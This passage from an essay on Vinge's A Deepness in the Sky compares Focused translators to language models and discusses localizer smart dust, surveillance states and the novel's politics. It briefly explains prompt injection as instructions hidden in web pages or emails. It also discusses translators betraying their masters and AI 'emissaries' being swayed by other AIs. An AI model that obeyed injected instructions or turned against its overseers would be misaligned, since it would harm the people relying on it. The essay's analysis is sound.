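Reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted, is hard to find in the novel. The technicians adjust brains directly, and the translators deceive their masters for the Spiders' sake, not to earn a better score.

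The comparison with training bias fits best, because a language model keeps the habits of the text it learned from and the Focused keep something of how they grew up. David Jones noticed that the most creative of them, Trixia, Ali Lin and Reynolt, all came from outside Emergent society, and suggested that people raised to be tools of the state would naturally be more docile when Focused. Worley points out that the Emergents normally educate people first and Focus them afterwards. Similarly, developers train a model on a broad range of text and then train it further for a particular job.

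One reader of the post objected that Vinge's AIs were more inclined than language models to act on their own. Worley replied that people also build agents out of language models, and that he saw the likeness mainly in the Slow Zone, not in the godlike minds further out. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it makes "tool" a worse description of both. Each Focused person has one overwhelming goal, which somebody else chose, and has lost the other concerns that would normally keep it in check.

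The larger difference from a language model is that the Focused are people. Trixia had a career, a sense of humour and a man, Ezr, who wanted to marry her and who spends the book trying to get her back. A language model has no earlier life to go back to. People wonder whether an AI can be wronged, but the novel leaves no such doubt about Trixia, because the reader meets her at dinner before she is Focused. Vinge presents Focus as slavery, which would be wrong even if the Focused never made a mistake.

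### Whose tool?

The translators' betrayal counts against the idea that a tool without goals of its own must be safe. The Emergents had taken away nearly everything their translators cared about, added obedience and put a brilliant manager in charge. This didn't prevent the betrayal, and readers on Usenet disagreed about why.

Matt Austern thought Reynolt would have called it a technical fault. The Spiders were changing the translators' programming through an unauthorised channel, and the translators were unusually vulnerable because their job was to pay attention to everything that came from the planet. On this account, the translators needn't have wanted anything. Language models are vulnerable to a similar attack, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model has to read for its work. Even a model with no goals of its own can be attacked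 this way, because the attacker can supply one.

Carey gave the translators more credit. She thought that Trixia had formed a plan against her masters' wishes and carried it out while still Focused. The Emergents had told Trixia to understand beings outside their society, through contacts they couldn't properly supervise, and after decades of this she had sided with those beings. If Carey is right, the goal the Emergents chose for Trixia led her to act against them.

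Vinge never shows the inside of a Focused mind, so both explanations remain possible. Either way, the Emergents were in a weak position because they depended on the translators for most of what they knew about the Spiders and had little to check the translations against.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a similar worry in *Into the mist* (2026). He expects people to send AI "emissaries" into places where AIs talk to each other, and to have them translate what they hear. He wants technology that gives us confidence that these emissaries will remain ours and won't be "swayed by the alien conversations" they have.

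According to Walton's *A Finite Future*, the Spiders also mistook the Focused translators for AIs in revolt, and so saw them as possible allies, while the Emergents saw them as equipment. The translators were people, but they really were in revolt, which endangered Nau and helped save the Spiders from his nuclear war.

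## Localizers and the Emergents' police state

Pham secretly uses the Emergents' surveillance system, while the Spiders act through the Emergents' translators. The system runs on localizers, dust-sized devices that each have a processor, sensors and a short-range radio. The Emergents spread millions of them through their base to watch everything their captives do, without knowing that Pham can see it too.

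### How a localizer finds its place

A single localizer is almost useless because its radio has a short range. Each one passes on its nearest neighbours' data along with its own, so a picture from one end of the base can pass from device to device until it reaches somebody's screen. Engineers call this a mesh network. It has no central station, and if some devices fail, the data can take another route.

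*Sensor Nation* (Goldstein, 2004), an article in IEEE Spectrum, explains how localizers find their positions. It covers the ones in Vinge's later fiction, set around 2020, but those in *A Deepness in the Sky* also time radio signals to do this. Each device is in contact with about a dozen others within 10 to 20 metres. It sends a neighbour a train of pulses and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. If the neighbour takes a known time *d* to reply, the distance between them is *c*(*t* − *d*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Four such distances, to neighbours that don't all lie in one plane, are enough to fix a position in three dimensions. The devices also share what they know about other neighbours, so each one can work out where it is in the whole cluster.

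Light travels a millimetre in about 3.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so to be accurate to a millimetre, a localizer has to measure the one-way travel time to within about 3 picoseconds. In 2004 Aether Wire & Location, the company whose work Vinge was drawing on, had a pager-sized device that was accurate to a centimetre, which allows ten times as much timing error.

In *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, the computer scientist John Regehr suggests a clock of about 100 GHz for the novel's localizers. Such a clock ticks every 10 picoseconds. In that time a radio signal travels 3 millimetres, enough to cover a distance of 1.5 millimetres and return. Regehr doesn't think the clock speed is a fundamental obstacle, because only a handful of circuits would have to run that fast.

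Regehr also collected what the novel says about the devices. A localizer is black, about 1 millimetre long and 0.4 wide, and light enough to drift on indoor air. It films in every direction and senses temperature, pressure and vibration. It can induce signals in computer networks and in human nerves, so two of them can show a person images through the optic nerve. Localizers can also very slowly build up grit around a switch until it is hard to use.

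Localizers draw their power from faint microwave pulses, ideally about ten a second, and run down within minutes if the pulses stop. Anyone who controls the microwaves can therefore shut the network down. Regehr estimated that a full charge would run one of the most efficient microcontrollers of his time for about a minute.

### Smart dust in 2026

Engineers call this kind of device "smart dust". Regehr was puzzled that so few people in the field seemed to have read the novel. The only reader he had found was Kris Pister, who helped start the field.

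In November 2002, Hal Finney's mailing-list post *Early work towards Vingean localizers* described an experiment in which a drone dropped thirty sensors along a desert road. The sensors formed a network and tracked passing vehicles. The basic circuit board was an inch square, and the team went from idea to demonstration in only sixty days. Finney thought another 20 to 30 years would easily be enough to produce Vinge's localizer net. Eugen Leitl (2002) thought this too optimistic for a barely visible device that also had to do serious computing, produce sound and video, and move around a little.

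Twenty-four years later, size is no longer the problem. In December 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) announced swimming robots of about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres that sense and respond to their surroundings. They can operate for months and cost about a penny each. Their computer came from the University of Michigan, according to its *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025). At the thickness Regehr assumed, a tenth of a millimetre, a localizer would have about thirteen times the volume of one of these robots.

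But the real devices do much less. *Scalable reflective communication for microscopic electronics* (2026) cites a battery-free wireless sensor with its own processor and exactly the volume Regehr calculated for a localizer, 0.04 cubic millimetres. It runs on 16 billionths of a watt, measures temperature and communicates by light, but it cannot film a room.

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) is a paper on searching Moon dust for traces of alien technology. It says the field began with plans for swarms of millimetre-sized computers and now also includes much smaller devices, many of which work passively and process little information. Power is still a difficulty. *Energy Harvesting for Self-Powered Microsystems* (2026) treats a network of a trillion battery-free devices as a goal, though it expresses the hope that the field will mature within five years.

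### Pham's back door

Robin Hanson (1999), in *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, noted that Pham bought the dust-sized localizers from one of the most advanced societies humans ever built, and that they later became standard on Qeng Ho ships. According to Leitl, Pham installed a secret back door when he ordered the batch.

After the ambush, Pham, still posing as the old windbag Trinli, lets the Emergents have the localizers, which delights them. Ritser Brughel, the head of security, switches on the microwaves and within three hours has a stable network of millions of processors across four hundred metres.

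The Emergents rightly suspect captured equipment and spend years searching its software for traps, but the code is too large and too old for anyone to understand completely. The localizers also supply their own technical manuals on request. There are at least three versions, and some leave out much of what the devices can do, so anyone who relied on one of those would think they had been thorough when they had not.

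The Emergents come to depend on the localizers because the devices work. But Pham understands the system better than they do and can do more with it. He can see what Brughel's people see without carrying any equipment, because the localizers act directly on his nerves. He can also use all of them together as a large computer and interfere with the system from inside. Each localizer that Brughel adds to watch the captives more closely also lets Pham see more.

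### How the Emergents rule

The Emergents' rulers call themselves Podmasters. Tomas Nau grew up as one, and Kara.Reviews points out that he doesn't think he is evil and believes he is only doing what he must to survive. Below the Podmasters are ordinary Emergents such as Trud Silipan and Jau Xin, who Jo Walton thinks are just trying to live their lives. The people who monitor the surveillance feeds are Focused.

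Nau keeps much of the crew in coldsleep at any one time. This saves supplies over the decades of waiting and makes the captives easier to control, because there are fewer people to watch and friends who are awake in different years can't plan anything together.

Qiwi Lisolet is a special problem for Nau because she is clever, she spends a lot of time with him, and he has lied to her about what he and Brughel did to her mother. Surveillance can't stop her from working out the truth, which she does several times. Each time, Nau has his technicians erase the memory, so she goes back to loving him instead of growing warier over the years, as most prisoners would.

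Some readers find this part of the book hard to forgive. One commenter on Walton's *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* complained that Vinge's villains are usually also rapists, and that the rape mainly serves to show how evil they are.

Trade is the only thing Nau allows that he wasn't raised to respect. Silipan gives a speech calling people who buy and sell the lowest form of life in any society. Vinge told Prometheus he meant this as libertarian content "in a dark and contrarian way". The Qeng Ho captives trade anyway, and ordinary Emergents discover they like trading. Over the decades the two groups partly merge. The market gives Nau's own people a taste for deals that don't go through him, but it doesn't free anyone who is Focused.

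### The shortage of watchers

Charles Stross, also a science fiction writer, wrote *The Panopticon Singularity* in early 2002 for a magazine that closed before printing it. The title refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could look into any cell. Stross thought earlier police states had been "limited by manpower". Each new recruit to a secret police force adds less than the one before, because somebody has to coordinate them all. Eventually the force takes so many workers that the economy suffers. An agency can keep adding machines without these limits, and they get cheaper every year.

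The Emergents have no machines that could do the watching, so they use Focused people. Counted in hours alone, the saving may be modest. Keeping one screen staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 guards working forty hours each. The Focused guard whom Douglas Muir described on Usenet watches for sixteen hours every day, so 1.5 of them would be enough. But Lydia Nickerson guessed that looking after each Focused person takes about one ordinary person's work. If so, the total rises to three people, which removes more than half the saving.

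The bigger gain is in attention. A Focused watcher also won't ignore something out of pity. Because the population is small and much of it is asleep, the Emergents can have someone pay attention to everything. It is less clear that they could do this across the three planets they rule at home.

*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, argues that AI has now taken over this kind of work. Computers have long been able to record where people go and whom they contact, but it took human analysts to understand what people were saying or to answer complicated questions about them. Schneier and Penney think AI makes even East Germany's network of human informants look archaic. China already has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, and they describe a man with unpaid loans whose face, name and ID number appeared on a billboard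 in Beijing after a camera recognised him. The Emergents' surveillance is limited by the need to feed and wash the people who do it, and AI removes that limit.

Both essays are also about what happens when a government can enforce every law. Stross pointed out that legislators often pass laws to send a message, and don't expect the police to catch everyone who breaks them. Many old laws survive only because nobody enforces them. With perfect enforcement, smoking cannabis would become impossible as well as illegal, and almost everyone would be guilty of something. Schneier and Penney use cannabis as an example of progress. The drug became legal in many places partly because people broke the law for decades and others gradually stopped minding. It is much harder to find out that a law is bad if nobody can break it.

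Pham's trick also has a parallel here. A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that the people with back doors into such a system "will rule without anyone knowing". Another complained that police officers were already using surveillance cameras to stalk women. People with access can abuse surveillance in these ways for private purposes even without a tyrant in charge.

### "Ubiquitous law enforcement"

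According to Regehr, one of Vinge's larger messages is that cheap sensors lead to total surveillance, then to a police state, and then to collapse or worse. The novel's term is "ubiquitous law enforcement", which goes further than surveillance. In a passage on Quotewise, Pham learns that a government has chosen this system, and every device containing a computer, "down to a child's rattle", now works for the state. Vinge calls this "the most extreme form of social control ever invented". Another line on Quotewise mentions a past era of ubiquitous law enforcement along with "some kind of distributed terror".

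Pham's reply suggests why this would destroy a civilisation, even though it sounds like a way to make one last: "So now they have to run everything." Once every device enforces the government's rules, the government has to decide what every device should allow. People can no longer quietly get around a stupid rule, and a government mistake affects everyone at once. This is close to the loss of slack that brings down other civilisations in the novel.

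By this standard the Emergents are surprisingly relaxed. They watch everything but don't enforce every rule, and Nau tolerates a black market he could crush. So their defeat doesn't really test the claim about ubiquitous law enforcement. That claim rests on a few brief histories of other worlds, and Vinge could simply decide that those worlds collapsed.

In a 2007 interview with Reason, *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge said the novel showed how a government could use technology to create "a whole new level of tyranny". He expected pressure for monitoring from many directions, since Hollywood, writers' unions and temperance groups would all like technology that makes people "do the right thing", so a police state could start to form without anyone planning it.

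But Vinge also thought these abuses might not matter. A modern economy needs millions of happy, creative people, so governments have reason to give them at least "the illusion of freedom". Such people are more resourceful than any government, and satisfying them might require an illusion closer to real freedom than anything a society has yet achieved. Nau's black market is a small example. He needs the cooperation of people he hasn't Focused, and the freedom he allows them becomes partly real. But he can also Focus creative people instead of keeping them happy, an option Vinge's argument leaves out.

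Finney thought Vinge's later fiction mostly made localizers look convenient, and that Vinge "basically trusts society not to do anything too stupid with them". Leitl called such trust "completely unwarranted" and pointed to the Emergents as Vinge's own warning about who benefits most from surveillance. Regehr, who worked on sensor networks, asked whether he could continue that work in good conscience. He decided the danger was real but probably no worse than several others facing humanity.

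### The libertarian reading

In *Interstellar travel, mercantile networks, bureaucracy and decentralization*, Stoddard and Grossberg read the novel as a contest between free trade and centralised power. The Qeng Ho are a loose network of traders who live by their reputation, and the worst thing they can say about someone is that he doesn't care about return business. The Emergents are a bureaucratic hierarchy. In his original review, Stoddard went further and argued that centralisation is one of the things that destroy civilisations in Vinge's future. He also enjoyed a joke in which Brughel takes over the captured Qeng Ho starship *Invisible Hand* and can't imagine why traders would choose a name that describes his own job so well.

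Vinge would have agreed with much of this. He told Prometheus that Emergent society was based on the antithesis of everything libertarian. Even the Spiders fit, since their king has so little power to tax that he can't pay for a war without overwhelming support in a public vote.

Other readers liked the book but not its politics. In the comments on Walton's essay, Henry Farrell was annoyed by what he took to be repeated hints that redistributive liberalism must end in something like Nau's regime. A reader called Del thought Vinge had perfectly described an aristocracy living off slaves but spoiled the description by calling the system collective. Brad DeLong, who usually can't stand preachy libertarianism, hardly noticed any here and thought the twentieth century had produced villains very like Nau and Brughel.

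Other parts of the plot fit the libertarian reading poorly. The traders spread the most dangerous surveillance technology in the book, with a back door and misleading manuals, which seems unlikely to win them return business. Their greatest hero has long dreamed of turning them into an empire, and for a while he is tempted to build it with Focus.

It is also unclear whether the Qeng Ho last because they are free. In April 1999, Hanson asked why a single solar system couldn't survive in the same way, by splitting into thousands of small places with weak ties between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), replying in the same thread, thought that tighter and more efficient organisations would always win wherever people could communicate quickly, and would then collapse because they had used up their spare capacity. If he is right, the Qeng Ho survive because of the distances between the stars, and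 competition, which libertarians usually trust, ruins everybody else.

The market loosens Nau's hold on his own people, but he stays in power for decades while it grows. He falls because Pham has lied to him about the localizers and the Spiders have been lying to him through his own translators. Afterwards, Pham plans to go to the Emergents' home worlds and free the Focused himself, rather than wait for trade to soften those societies.
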